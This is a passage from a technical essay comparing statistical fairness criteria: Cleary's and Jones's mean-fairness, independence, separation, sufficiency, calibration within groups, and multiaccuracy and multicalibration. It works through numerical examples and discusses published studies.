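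Mean-fairness allows predictions here that are 0.2 too high for one half of group a and 0.2 too low for the other. But even zero error at every score does not guarantee that an independence condition holds when there are more than two possible outcomes. Suppose that, at every score, a quarter of group a earns a 1, half earns a 2 and a quarter earns a 3, while half of group b earns a 1 and half earns a 3. Suppose also that 80% of group a but only 20% of group b scored 60.

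The average grade is then 2 at both scores in both groups, so predicting a 2 for everyone meets Cleary's criterion. The test scores violate demographic parity because 80% of one group and 20% of the other get the higher score. They violate separation because the same percentages hold among students who earned a 3. They also violate sufficiency because, at either score, a quarter of group a and half of group b earn a 3.

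The relation between mean-fairness and separation is closer to a conflict. Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, study the requirement that the average prediction minus the actual rate be the same in every group. They call this base rate tracking, and it amounts to equal average errors. Let s be a group's success rate, u the average prediction among its members who fail, and v the average shortfall from 1 among those who succeed. The group's average overprediction is

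(1 − s)u − sv = u − s(u + v).

If separation holds, u and v are the same in both groups. The average errors can then be equal only if the groups have the same success rate or u + v is zero, in which case every prediction is perfect. Mean-fairness in every group implies equal average errors, so it is also incompatible with separation when success rates differ and the predictions are imperfect.

Jones's rank criteria are a partial exception, because the independence conditions together guarantee them. By a rule that Barocas and colleagues use in their proofs, A ⊥ R and A ⊥ Y | R imply that the group is jointly independent of score and outcome. A group that makes up 40% of the population then makes up 40% of any top portion of the ranking by score or by outcome, so the general standard holds, apart from ties and chance variation.

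A test can meet the general standard without satisfying any of the three independence conditions. For example, if groups have different but overlapping outcomes, shuffling a perfect test's scores within each group makes the test violate all three conditions, although it still meets the standard.

### Making the prediction error a variable

A defender of the independence conditions could reply that the list of variables is too short. Cleary's and Jones's mean-fair criteria concern the prediction error, so the defender could define a new variable, U = Y − Ŷ, and require U ⊥ A. The renaming argument does not immediately rule this out, because U combines two of the old variables. *Bayesian forecasting with information theory* makes an exception for such cases and notes that conditional mutual information can change when a new definition mixes variables.

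Machine learning researchers have proposed exactly this criterion. Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019) call it "equalized residuals" in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, where a residual is a prediction error. Their example is car insurance, where young drivers cost more in claims than older ones. Demographic parity would require the same average price at every age, so older drivers would generally pay more than they cost and younger ones less. Equalized residuals allows prices to follow costs, as long as the errors do not depend on age.

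Independence of the errors makes their averages equal, but not necessarily zero. If U ⊥ A, then

E(U | A = a) = E(U | A = b) = E(U).

At the college that predicts 0.5 for everyone, 60 students in each group have an error of +0.5 and 40 have an error of −0.5. The errors have the same distribution in both groups, so U ⊥ A holds, but the average error in each group is +0.1.

The requirement is stricter than mean-fairness in another respect. In the example where group a always earned a 2 and group b earned a 1 or a 3, a prediction of 2 was mean-fair to both groups. But the errors were always 0 in group a and either +1 or −1 in group b, so they were not independent of the group. Independence of the errors is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for mean-fairness.

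One could drop independence and require only equal average errors, which is closer to mean-fairness. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) describes such a criterion, "balanced residuals", which Calders and colleagues proposed in 2013. Žliobaitė first explains it as a balance of underpredictions and overpredictions within each group, which would be mean-fairness. She then says that the average residuals should be equal, and her formula subtracts one group's average from the other's. These requirements differ, because the formula also gives zero when the college underpredicts both groups equally.

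*Fair Regression for Health Care Spending* (2019) proposes a measure with the same limitation for formulas that predict health care costs. The measure compares the residual of each person in an undercompensated group with that of each person outside it, and weights each pair according to the difference in their actual costs. If the formula predicted everyone's cost $500 too low, the error would not affect the measure, because the $500 would cancel in every pair.

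Stewart and colleagues give a numerical example of base rate tracking. An algorithm assigns three Asian people a risk of 5/6 each, and two of the three reoffend. It assigns three Hispanic people a risk of 1/2 each, and one of the three reoffends. The average risk exceeds the reoffending rate by 1/6 in both groups, so base rate tracking holds.

They also consider a version that divides the average prediction by the actual rate instead of subtracting. The algorithm in the example fails this version because its ratios are 1.25 and 1.5. But this version too requires only that the ratios be equal. If the algorithm had assigned risks of 1/3 and 1/6, both ratios would be 0.5, and it would have passed despite predicting only half the actual amount of reoffending in each group.

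If average errors differ between groups, at least one of them must differ from zero, so the predictions are not mean-fair to every group. *Reevaluating COMPAS* used four measures of how far the program departs from base rate tracking across ethnic groups, and found significant deviations on all four. If the deviations had been zero, the program could still have overpredicted every group by the same amount.

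To get from equal average errors to mean-fairness, one more fact is needed. If group a makes up a share p of the population, the overall average error is

E(U) = p E(U | A = a) + (1 − p) E(U | A = b).

When the two group averages are equal, both equal E(U), so they are zero if and only if E(U) is zero. Mean-fairness in every group is therefore equivalent to equal average errors across groups plus an overall average error of zero.

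An overall error of zero is a condition on the level of the predictions and does not refer to groups. Independence from A requires errors to have the same distribution in every group, but that distribution can have any average. The renaming argument therefore applies to U as well. If the college subtracts 10 from every prediction, every error rises by 10, which renames the values of U without changing whether U is independent of A.

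The training method that Grari and colleagues propose has one term for each of these two requirements. The program minimises the average squared error plus a penalty for dependence between the error and the protected attribute. One version of the penalty uses the maximal correlation, which is the highest correlation obtainable between any function of the error and any function of the attribute. Adding the same amount to every prediction does not change this penalty, because a function of the error can subtract the amount again. But it does change the average squared error, which equals

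variance of U + (average of U)².

If the program can freely raise or lower all its predictions by the same amount, it fits its training data best when the average of U is zero. The accuracy term therefore sets the overall level, and the fairness penalty only brings the groups' errors closer together.

Ordinary regression supplies the overall zero in the same way, and an early version of the error-based reply relied on it. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that Darlington compared criteria in 1971 by whether the errors in predicting Y from R were uncorrelated with the group. Write ρ for a correlation, with subscripts for the two variables. They attribute the property to the criterion ρ_AR = ρ_AY × ρ_RY, but the algebra points to a different one. If all the variables have mean 0 and variance 1, the regression line is Ŷ = ρ_RY R, and the correlation between error and group is zero when

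ρ_AY − ρ_RY ρ_AR = 0, or ρ_AR = ρ_AY / ρ_RY.

This is the formula that Darlington used to restate Cleary's criterion. With two groups, zero correlation makes the average error the same in both, and least-squares fitting makes the errors add up to zero across the pool, so the average error is zero in each group. Zero correlation would not guarantee this if the line had been fitted at another college.

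A more inventive reply is to treat the prediction and the outcome as two sets of measurements. Each member of group a contributes two entries to a list: the predicted value, labelled "forecast", and the actual value, labelled "result". The values must then be independent of the labels. If they are, forecasts and results have the same distribution in group a, so they have the same average and the predictions are mean-fair. If both take only the values 0 and 1, as with selection and success, the condition is equivalent to mean-fairness. In the example with 80 places, it holds for group a because the college selected 60 of the group's 100 members and 60 were successful.

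This is an independence condition for a single group, but its variables are the label and the combined list of values, not A, R and Y. Making that list already puts forecasts and results on one scale. If the college added 10 to every prediction before making the list, the condition would fail, as mean-fairness does.

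## When Cleary's criterion, applied to every group, approaches sufficiency

Hutchinson and Mitchell find no independence condition that matches Cleary's criterion, but their table pairs it with sufficiency when the criterion holds for every group and the score and outcome have a bivariate normal distribution. Both statements can be right, because a test that satisfies the criterion for every group at once must meet a condition that does not arise for one group alone. That condition is equivalent to sufficiency when the outcome has only two values. For graded outcomes, a normal distribution does not guarantee this equivalence.

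### One prediction rule for every group

If a college has already made its predictions, applying Cleary's criterion to every group produces only a separate verdict on each one. Applying it involves comparing groups when the college is judging the test itself and can still choose how to turn scores into predictions.

For group a alone, the college can always choose well. At each score, it predicts the average outcome of the members of group a who received that score, and the errors then average zero at every score, however bad the test is. To do the same for groups a and b with one rule, the college needs a prediction at each score that equals both groups' averages. Such a number exists only if

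Groups a and b have the same expected outcome Y at every score r that both groups receive: E(Y | R = r, A = a) = E(Y | R = r, A = b).

This condition is comparative. If the members of group b who scored 60 had earned better grades, no single prediction could be right for both groups at that score, although nothing about group a would have changed.

Sufficiency has the same form but is stricter:

P(Y ≤ y | R = r, A = a) = P(Y ≤ y | R = r, A = b) for every such score r and every outcome level y.

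Equal distributions have equal averages, so whenever sufficiency holds, some rule satisfies Cleary's criterion for every group. The remaining questions are when equal averages guarantee equal distributions and whether the rule can be a straight line.

Testing researchers do not always distinguish averages from distributions. In *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts describe Cleary's definition as requiring the same regression of outcome on score in every group, but write the requirement as f(Y | X) = f(Y | X, G), where Y is the outcome, X the score and G the group. If f stands for a distribution, as it usually does in such formulas, the equation is the sufficiency condition.

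### Outcomes with two values

At the original college, every student earned either a 2.0 or a 3.0. An average of 2.75 among the students who scored 60 therefore means that 75% of them earned a 3.0, since no other mix of the two grades has that average. In general, if Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, then

E(Y | R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a).

When the outcome is either 0 or 1, its average is the probability of success, so groups with equal averages have the same outcome distribution. A rule that satisfies Cleary's criterion for every group at every score therefore exists if and only if sufficiency holds. This equivalence does not require normality, which a two-valued outcome cannot have. The renaming argument also fails here, because replacing 0 and 1 with any other two numbers only shifts and rescales the outcome, and the college can shift and rescale its predictions to match.

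Raju, Steinhaus and colleagues, in *A Logistic Regression Model for Personnel Selection*, propose a version of this condition for hiring. They forecast an applicant's chance of success at score x with an S-shaped curve,

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.7 k (x − m))),

where m is the score at which success and failure are equally likely, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. If majority and minority applicants have different curves, the chance of success depends on the group as well as the score, which Raju and colleagues call "a clear case of selection bias". In the vocabulary of machine learning, it is a failure of sufficiency.

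They fitted the curve to 84,808 US Air Force enlistees, using a mathematics test with 25 questions. Success meant a final grade of at least 84 at technical school. The curve predicts a 50% chance of success at a score of 14.59 and about a 69% chance at a score of 20. For scores from 7 to 23, its predictions were within 4 percentage points of the actual success rate. At a score of 4, which few enlistees received, the prediction was off by 16 percentage points.

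Those errors concern the enlistees as a whole, so they don't reflect differences between groups. They show why the exact match requires predictions that can follow the actual success rates. A line or curve of a fixed shape can miss those rates at some scores, and Cleary's criterion then fails even if sufficiency holds.

Raju and colleagues split the enlistees' range of grades into two categories at 84. Checking sufficiency on that split would cover only that pass mark. For the grades themselves, sufficiency requires people with the same score to have the same chance of reaching any given mark, whether 75, 84 or 90, regardless of group.

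### Unequal spread around the same line

Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass pointed out in 1971 that two groups can share a regression line and still have different rates of wrong selections and wrong rejections. Hutchinson and Mitchell explain that this is because outcomes can scatter more widely around the line in one group than in the other.

Suppose the outcome is a mark out of 100, and the common line predicts 60 for everyone with a certain test score. Their actual marks are normally distributed around 60 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 5 in group a and 15 in group b. Cleary's criterion holds for both groups at this score. If the pass mark is 50, a member of group a fails only if their mark is more than two standard deviations below the prediction, while a member of group b fails if their mark is more than two thirds of a standard deviation below it.

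| Pass mark | Chance of passing, group a | Chance of passing, group b |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 75% |
| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 70 | 2% | 25% |

Sufficiency fails because people with the same score have different chances of passing in the two groups. Moving the prediction line would not fix this, because group b's wider spread lowers its members' chances when the pass mark is below the prediction and raises them when the pass mark is above it.

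Einhorn and Bass proposed a criterion based on chances instead of averages. It requires applicants who only just qualify to be equally likely to succeed in every group. Cole explains that this holds when the pass mark minus the predicted outcome at the cut-off, divided by the standard deviation of outcomes around the group's line, is the same in every group. An employer who wants at least a 70% chance of success needs a prediction about 0.52 standard deviations above the pass mark. If the pass mark is 50, the prediction must be 52.6 for group a and 57.9 for group b. Members of group b therefore need a higher test score, even though the groups share a line.

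Cole objects that the rule reduces the chances of selection for any group whose performance the test predicts badly. This is true if the employer demands a better than even chance of success. An employer who would accept a 30% chance could take members of group a with predictions as low as 47.4 and members of group b with predictions as low as 42.1, so predicting group b's performance badly would help that group.

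Hutchinson and Mitchell place Einhorn and Bass's criterion beside sufficiency because both concern the probability of an outcome given a score. But Einhorn and Bass compare people at their own group's cut-off score, which may differ between groups, while sufficiency compares people with the same score. A selector can often satisfy Einhorn and Bass's criterion by moving the cut-offs, even when sufficiency fails.

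The example also shows that the condition in Hutchinson and Mitchell's table lacks a requirement that outcomes at a given score have the same standard deviation in every group. If score and outcome are bivariate normal within a group, the outcomes at score r are normal, with mean c + dr and a standard deviation σ that is the same at every score. Cleary's criterion, applied to every group, requires the groups to have the same c and d. Sufficiency also requires them to have the same σ, which normality within each group does not ensure.

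Hutchinson and Mitchell may have meant that score and outcome are bivariate normal in the whole pool, but Cleary's criterion does not imply sufficiency under that assumption either. Suppose group a contains the half of the students in such a pool whose grades are closest to the regression line, and group b contains the other half. Errors above and below the line balance in each group at every score, so the common line meets Cleary's criterion for both. But at any given score, the grades in group a are all closer to the prediction than those in group b, so sufficiency fails.

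If score and outcome were jointly normal both in each group and in the pool, Cleary's criterion would match sufficiency. But this would require score and outcome to have the same joint distribution in both groups, because a mixture of two different normal distributions is never normal. All three independence conditions would then hold.

Cleary's criterion, applied to every group, gives sufficiency when the prediction errors at each score have the same distribution in every group, whatever its shape. One of Cole's invented cases meets this condition, with two groups that share a regression line and have equally spread normal errors. Selecting the highest predicted outcomes and following Einhorn and Bass then both give a cut-off test score of 0.71 for each group. Anyone at the cut-off has a 66% chance of success.

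Real groups can have nearly equal spread around their prediction lines. Aguinis and colleagues give standard deviations and correlations for the white and Black workers' job ratings in Rotundo and Sackett's study, which imply that ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.98 around the white workers' line and 1.01 around the Black workers' line. If the lines had been the same and the errors normally distributed, sufficiency would have very nearly held: among workers with a predicted rating one point above a given pass mark, white workers would have had an 85% chance of reaching it and Black workers 84%.

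### One curve and two straight lines

A test can also satisfy sufficiency while the groups' fitted lines differ. Suppose grades rise steeply at low scores and then level off. Half of group a scores 60 and half scores 80, while half of group b scores 40 and half scores 60. The groups are the same size, and students who scored 60 have the same mix of grades in both groups.

| Score | Who received it | Average grade | Group a's line | Group b's line | Common line |
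|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Group b | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 60 | Both groups | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 80 | Group a | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

Sufficiency holds because 60 is the only score that both groups received, and the grades at that score do not depend on the group. But the two groups' lines describe different stretches of the same curve, so group a's line rises by 0.01 for each point on the test and group b's by 0.05. A researcher who compared the slopes in the usual way, with enough students, would find a significant difference and conclude that the test was biased.

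The common line is also wrong by 0.2 of a grade point at every score. If the college predicted the averages in the third column, Cleary's criterion would hold for both groups at every score, so the error comes from using a straight line. This kind of error is most likely when the groups' scores overlap little, because researchers then have few people from different groups with the same score whose outcomes they can compare directly.

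### Darlington's correlation formula

Darlington's restatement of Cleary's criterion, ρ_AR = ρ_AY / ρ_RY, is equivalent, as Hutchinson and Mitchell note, to a partial correlation of zero between group and outcome, controlling for the score. To find a partial correlation, one predicts both variables from the score with straight lines and then correlates the two sets of errors. The formula is

ρ_AY·R = (ρ_AY − ρ_AR ρ_RY) / √((1 − ρ_AR²)(1 − ρ_RY²)),

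and the top line is zero when Darlington's equation holds.

Under this equation, the worse a test predicts the outcome, the more strongly its scores must correlate with the group, as Hutchinson and Mitchell observe from Darlington's graph. The graph assumes a correlation of 0.2 between group and outcome. If the test correlates with the outcome at 0.5, its correlation with the group must be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the test correlates with the outcome at only 0.25, its correlation with the group must be 0.8, and below 0.2 no test can satisfy the equation. This happens because the scores have to account for the whole difference in outcomes between the groups, and a weak predictor can do that only if the groups' scores are far apart.

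Cleary's criterion implies the equation even without normality, although Hutchinson and Mitchell believe that the restatement is valid only if group, score and outcome are jointly normal. Joint normality is impossible with two groups, because A has only two values. With two groups and a common regression line, the equation holds exactly when each group's average error is zero, whatever the shape of the distributions. It then expresses the looser interpretation of Cleary's criterion.

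The equation doesn't express the stricter interpretation, which requires zero error at every score. The two groups whose regression lines crossed at a score of 50 had the same average score and the same average grade, so ρ_AR and ρ_AY were both zero and the equation held. But the common line was wrong for both groups at both scores, and sufficiency failed.

Joint normality connects the equation to sufficiency. When three variables are jointly normal, the partial correlation equals the correlation among people with the same score, and a zero correlation among those people means independence. Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996) warn in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence* that neither fact can be relied on without normality. Their example has three two-way tables of counts, which one can read as the results of 48 people on a test with three possible scores.

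| Score | Successes in group a | Successes in group b | Success rate in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 12 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 12 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% |

The groups have the same success rate at each score, so sufficiency holds. But the partial correlation is −0.130, not zero, when group b and success are coded as the higher values. The relation between score and success is not linear, so removing the linear part leaves some information about the score in the errors.

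The same data violate Cleary's criterion if the predictions come from a common regression line. The line predicts success rates of 62.5%, 50% and 37.5% at the three scores. Its average prediction for group a is 52%, but 58% of the group succeeded. For group b, the average prediction is 48%, but only 42% succeeded. So even with a two-valued outcome, Cleary's criterion can fail to match sufficiency if the college uses a straight line. Predicting the actual success rate at each score would remove the error for both groups. A success rate that falls and then rises is unusual for a test, but a milder curve can produce smaller errors of the same kind.

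Vargha and colleagues trace the misunderstanding to a 1940 statistics text by Peters and Van Voorhis, who took a partial correlation to be the correlation between two variables when a third is held constant. Korn (1984), in *The Ranges of Limiting Values of Some Partial Correlations under Conditional Independence*, shows that the ordinary partial correlation and two rank-based versions need not approach zero as the sample grows, even when the variables are conditionally independent. To check whether sufficiency holds, a researcher should compare outcomes at each score.

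### Unreliable scores and groups with different averages

Luck in test scores can lead a college to overpredict a lower-scoring group's grades. It can also make sufficiency fail, even if the test measures everyone's ability equally well. The clearest case is a test used to predict scores on another version of itself. Reilly (1973), in *A Note on Minority Group Test Bias Studies*, concludes that even then, under certain conditions, the groups' regression lines should have equal slopes but different intercepts.

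The earlier example of luck in test scores had two groups 10 points apart in average ability, with luck responsible for 20% of the variation in scores within each group. Testing researchers call this a reliability of 0.8. If ability averages 50 in group a and 60 in group b, and scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the best estimate of a person's ability follows from the score and the group average:

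estimated ability = 0.8 × score + 0.2 × group average.

The estimate for someone who scored 60 is 58 in group a and 60 in group b. These are also the average scores that people who scored 60 in each group get on the second version, where their luck averages zero. The two groups' lines are 2 points apart at every score.

For a different outcome, such as grades, the gap between the lines is

(1 − reliability) × difference in average ability × effect of one point of ability on the outcome.

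With a reliability of 0.9, the gap in the retest example would shrink to 1 point. It disappears only if the scores contain no luck or the groups have the same average.

Sufficiency fails for the same reason. If the pass mark on the second version is 60, people who scored 60 on the first have a 37% chance of passing if they are in group a and a 50% chance if they are in group b. The outcome measures the same ability in both groups, so this is a counterexample to an inference by Raju and colleagues. They hold that if a test is relatively free of biased questions and the groups still have different success curves, the outcome must measure different things in the two groups.

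Borsboom and colleagues point out that the direction of the apparent bias also depends on which variable one predicts. If a college predicts the second score from the first with group b's line, it overpredicts group a by 2 points, so the test seems biased in group a's favour. If it instead predicts the first score from the second, the test seems biased against group a. People who got 60 on the second version had averaged 58 on the first in group a and 60 in group b, so members of group a had received lower test scores, on average, than members of group b who later performed equally well.

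Borsboom and colleagues would therefore define an unbiased test as one on which people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores in every group, a property psychometricians call measurement invariance. They cite proofs by Roger Millsap that, except in unusual situations, such a test cannot also have the same regression line in groups that differ in ability. Their strongest argument is that one way to equalise the lines is to add questions biased against the lower-scoring group.

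In the retest example, suppose the first version is made harder for group a, so that every member loses 2.5 points. The members who now score 60 would have scored 62.5 before, and their average on the second version is 0.8 × 62.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 60, the same as in group b. The two groups' lines now coincide at every score. The errors are normal with the same spread in both groups, so sufficiency holds too. Yet members of group a now score 2.5 points lower on the first version than equally able members of group b.

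This is a strong reason not to treat equal lines, or sufficiency, as evidence that a test measures ability fairly. It is a weaker objection to Cleary's definition, because that definition concerns errors in predicting an outcome. The altered test lets a college use one rule to predict the second score correctly on average for both groups, and the original test does not.

A different way of fitting the line would hide the gap without improving the predictions. *Modeling Group Differences in OLS and Orthogonal Regression* (2010) contrasts ordinary least squares, which minimises squared vertical distances from the line, with orthogonal regression, which minimises squared perpendicular distances. In the retest example, orthogonal regression would give both groups the same line, with the second score equal to the first. But this line would predict 60 for members of group a who go on to average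 58. Cleary's definition concerns prediction errors, which are vertical distances.

Reporting scores too coarsely has much the same effect as luck. If the original college recorded both of its scores as "pass", sufficiency would fail, because 65% of group a and 35% of group b would earn a 3.0 with the same recorded score.

The formulas of Vargha and colleagues for normal variables indicate how large this effect can be. Suppose a score correlates at 0.7 with the outcome and at 0.5 with an attribute such as age, and age adds no information about the outcome once the score is known. The partial correlation between age and outcome, controlling for the score, is then zero. It rises to about 0.17 if a researcher records only whether each score is above or below the median. Studies that sort scores into bins before testing sufficiency, as the Danish admissions study did with five bins, can therefore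 find a difference between groups that would not exist among people with exactly the same score.

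## Machine learning conditions that judge each group on its own

No independence condition can express Cleary's or Jones's criteria, but other fairness conditions in machine learning can. These conditions compare predicted values with actual outcomes, so they detect errors that the independence conditions miss.

### Calibration within groups

A score is calibrated within group a if

E(Y | R = r, A = a) = r for every score r that members of group a receive.

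When the outcome is success or failure, this means 75% of the group's members with a score of 0.75 succeed. The score must be on the same scale as the outcome, so admission test scores of 40 and 60 cannot be calibrated. But the original college could instead report each student's chance of earning a 3.0, which is 0.25 for a student who scored 40 and 0.75 for one who scored 60. In group a, 5 of the 20 students with the lower score and 60 of the 80 with the higher score earned a 3.0, so the new scores are calibrated within group a.

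This calculation does not involve any other group. If nobody in group b had earned a 3.0, the scores would not be calibrated within group b, but that would not change whether they are calibrated within group a. Calibration within a group therefore passes the fixed-group test.

When the score is itself the prediction, calibration within group a means zero prediction error at every score. This is the stricter interpretation of Cleary's criterion, applied to predictions fixed in advance. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) write in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* that calibration was introduced as a fairness criterion in educational testing and that the Cleary criterion formalised it. But they describe Cleary's criterion as a comparison of regression slopes between groups, and they sometimes use "group calibration" to mean sufficiency, so they mainly connect calibration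 to the comparative side of Cleary's definition.

Liu and colleagues measure calibration and sufficiency separately. Their calibration gap for group a is the average distance between its members' scores and the group's actual success rates at those scores. Their sufficiency gap is the average distance between the group's success rates and those of the whole population at the same scores. Suppose a program gives all 200 applicants a score of 0.6, and 60 of the 100 in group a and 40 of the 100 in group b succeed. The calibration gap is 0 for group a and 0.2 for group b. The success rate in the whole population is 50%, so both groups have a sufficiency gap of 0.1. If 20 more members of group b succeeded, group a's calibration gap would stay at 0, but its sufficiency gap would fall from 0.1 to 0 even though group a's scores and success rate hadn't changed.

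Stewart and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a score calibrated within a group is also mean-fair to that group. However, a mean-fair score need not be calibrated.

A score can be calibrated without being informative. Liu and colleagues point out that predicting each group's average outcome for all its members satisfies both calibration and sufficiency. The college could ignore the test and predict a 65% chance of a 3.0 for everyone in group a and a 35% chance for everyone in group b.

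### How calibration and sufficiency are related

For yes-or-no outcomes, calibration within every group implies sufficiency. If the score is calibrated within groups a and b, then at any score r that both groups receive,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r = P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = b).

People with the same score therefore have the same chance of success in either group.

A sufficient score is not necessarily calibrated, but relabeling its values in the same way for everyone makes it calibrated within every group. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) cites Barocas and colleagues for this result. Let f(r) be the success rate among everyone who scored r. Under sufficiency, people who scored r succeed at this rate in every group. Replace each score r with f(r). This merges any scores that had the same success rate, but the merged set still has that rate in each group. So in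 every group, a share f(r) of the people with the new score f(r) succeeds, which means the new score is calibrated within every group.

The college can apply this renaming without knowing an applicant's group, because f is the same for everybody. At the original college, f turns 40 into 0.25 and 60 into 0.75.

With graded outcomes, calibration no longer implies sufficiency, because two groups can have the same average grade at a score but different distributions of grades. Sufficiency still implies calibration after each score r is renamed f(r), if f(r) is the average outcome at that score instead of the success rate.

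The proof also shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a score is calibrated within every group if and only if it is sufficient and calibrated in the whole population. Sufficiency means that people with the same score have the same success rate in every group, and calibration in the whole population then ensures that this shared rate equals the score.

Stewart and colleagues give an example in which only the second part is missing. If 20% of the Asian people and 20% of the Hispanic people with a risk score of 0.8 reoffend, the score has the same meaning in both groups but greatly exaggerates the risk in each. They leave open whether the exaggeration is unfair or only inaccurate. The disagreement over Broome's theory is about the same question, since under a comparative theory of fairness, a score that is equally wrong about everyone is not unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic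 Fairness* covers non-comparative complaints without deciding whether they belong under fairness or justice.

Some definitions of approximate calibration do not require scores to match actual success rates. In *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, Benger and Ligett adopt a measure from earlier research that takes the size of the covariance between group and outcome among people with the same score, then averages it over all scores. This measure is comparative, even though it has "calibration" in its name. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, it is zero whenever the groups have the same success rate at each score, however far that rate is from the score. A college that gives everyone a score of 0.5 when 60% of each group succeeds would get a perfect result.

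### Multiaccuracy and mean-fairness

Multiaccuracy is the closest machine learning counterpart to Jones's mean-fairness. Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Multicalibration*, introduced it along with a stronger condition, multicalibration, and Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, developed it for yes-or-no classification. Let f(x) be the prediction for a person with features x, and y(x) the outcome. Let C be a collection of functions, each of which gives every person a value between −1 and 1. The predictions are multiaccurate with tolerance α if

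E[c(x) (f(x) − y(x))] ≤ α for every c in C.

Suppose that c is 1 for members of a group S and 0 for everyone else. The left side is then

P(S) × (average prediction in S − average outcome in S),

where P(S) is the group's share of the population. This limits overprediction, and including −c in the collection limits underprediction in the same way. If α is zero, the average prediction in S must equal the average outcome in S, which is mean-fairness. Exact multiaccuracy for a family of groups is therefore the same as mean-fairness to each group in the family.

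Kim and colleagues do not cite Jones, but the equivalence follows directly from the two definitions. Hutchinson and Mitchell's 2019 table has a dash where a machine learning equivalent of mean-fairness would go, although multiaccuracy had already been published.

With a positive tolerance α, multiaccuracy protects small groups less than large ones, because the formula multiplies a group's average error by its share of the population. If α is 0.01, a group that makes up half the population can have an average error of up to 0.02, but one that makes up 2% can have an average error of up to 0.5.

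Multiaccuracy also covers many more groups than Jones had in mind. Kim and colleagues give the example of all groups defined by a combination of four features, such as race, gender and two others. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 77,520 such groups, and each person belongs to 4,845 of them. The regression that makes predictions mean-fair gives each group its own intercept, so it would need 77,520 intercepts here. Kim and colleagues instead use a second program, which they call an auditor, to look for groups with large average errors.

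### Correcting predictions group by group

Multicalibration requires approximate calibration within every group in the family, where the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), an earlier version of Hebert-Johnson and colleagues' paper, gives an algorithm for each condition. For multiaccuracy, the program finds a group whose average prediction is wrong and shifts all of that group's predictions by the average error. For multicalibration, it makes the same correction in smaller sets of people:

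1. Sort the predictions into narrow bins, such as 0.70 to 0.75.
2. For each group and each bin, find the members of the group whose predictions fall in the bin. Skip the set if it has too few people.
3. Estimate the set's average outcome minus its average prediction.
4. If this difference is larger than the tolerance, add it to the prediction of everyone in the set, keeping all predictions between 0 and 1.
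5. Repeat with the new predictions until no set needs a correction.

The formal definitions use each person's true probability of success instead of the actual outcome, but in a large set of people the two have nearly the same average.

Suppose a college predicts a 50% chance of success for each of 200 students. It wants to check its predictions for four overlapping groups: women, men, first-generation students (whose parents did not attend college) and students who are not first-generation. Each row of the table represents 50 students.

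| Students | Actual success rate | Initial prediction | After correcting women and men | After correcting first-generation and other students | After correcting sets with the same prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation women | 90% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Other women | 50% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| First-generation men | 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Other men | 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

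70% of women and 40% of men succeed, so the program first raises the women's predictions by 0.2 and lowers the men's by 0.1. First-generation students now have an average prediction of 0.55 but a success rate of 65%, so the program raises their predictions by 0.1. It lowers the other students' predictions by 0.1 because their average prediction is higher than their success rate.

The predictions are now multiaccurate, and so mean-fair, for all four groups, but they are wrong by 0.1 in every row of the table. This includes the women in the second row, for whom the initial prediction of 0.5 was correct.

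Multicalibration requires more corrections, because 90% of the women with a prediction of 0.8 succeed and 50% of the women with a prediction of 0.6 succeed. Correcting the predictions for these two sets, and for the corresponding sets of men, gives the last column. The program then stops, because the predictions are calibrated within all four groups.

The program always stops, because each correction makes the predictions more accurate. If a set has an average error of e, adding e to its predictions lowers its mean squared error by e². If the set makes up a share w of the population, the population's mean squared error falls by we². Suppose the program corrects only sets that contain at least 1% of the population and have an average error of more than 0.1. Each correction then lowers the population's mean squared error by more than 0.0001. That error cannot start above 1 or fall below 0,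 so there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

Kim and colleagues tested their multiaccuracy method in 2018 on a program that classified faces as female or male. They trained the program on more than 200,000 images and tested it on 6,880 others, where it misclassified 23.1% of women and 0.7% of men. Their auditor did not receive anyone's race or gender. After seven rounds of corrections, the error rate had fallen to 11.3% for women and risen to 3.2% for men. For Black women, it fell from 20.4% to 8.2%.

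The improvement for women was large, but the men's error rate more than quadrupled, which is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' conclusion that their method "does not harm the populations that are already classified well". Their formal guarantee is weaker than that, since it allows a group's error rate to triple, plus a margin. They also report that the overall error rate fell from 5.4% to 4.1%, but 21% of the faces were female, so combining the separate rates for women and men gives 4.9%. The results are misclassification rates, not average prediction errors, so they do not show how close the program came to mean-fairness.

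More recent research has focused on scale and how much data multicalibration needs. *MCGrad* (2025) presents multicalibration for web-scale systems. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses weak labels, which give only partial or indirect evidence of the outcome, to measure multicalibration on real data and to correct the predictions. In simulations, the measurement error was inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it took four times as much data.

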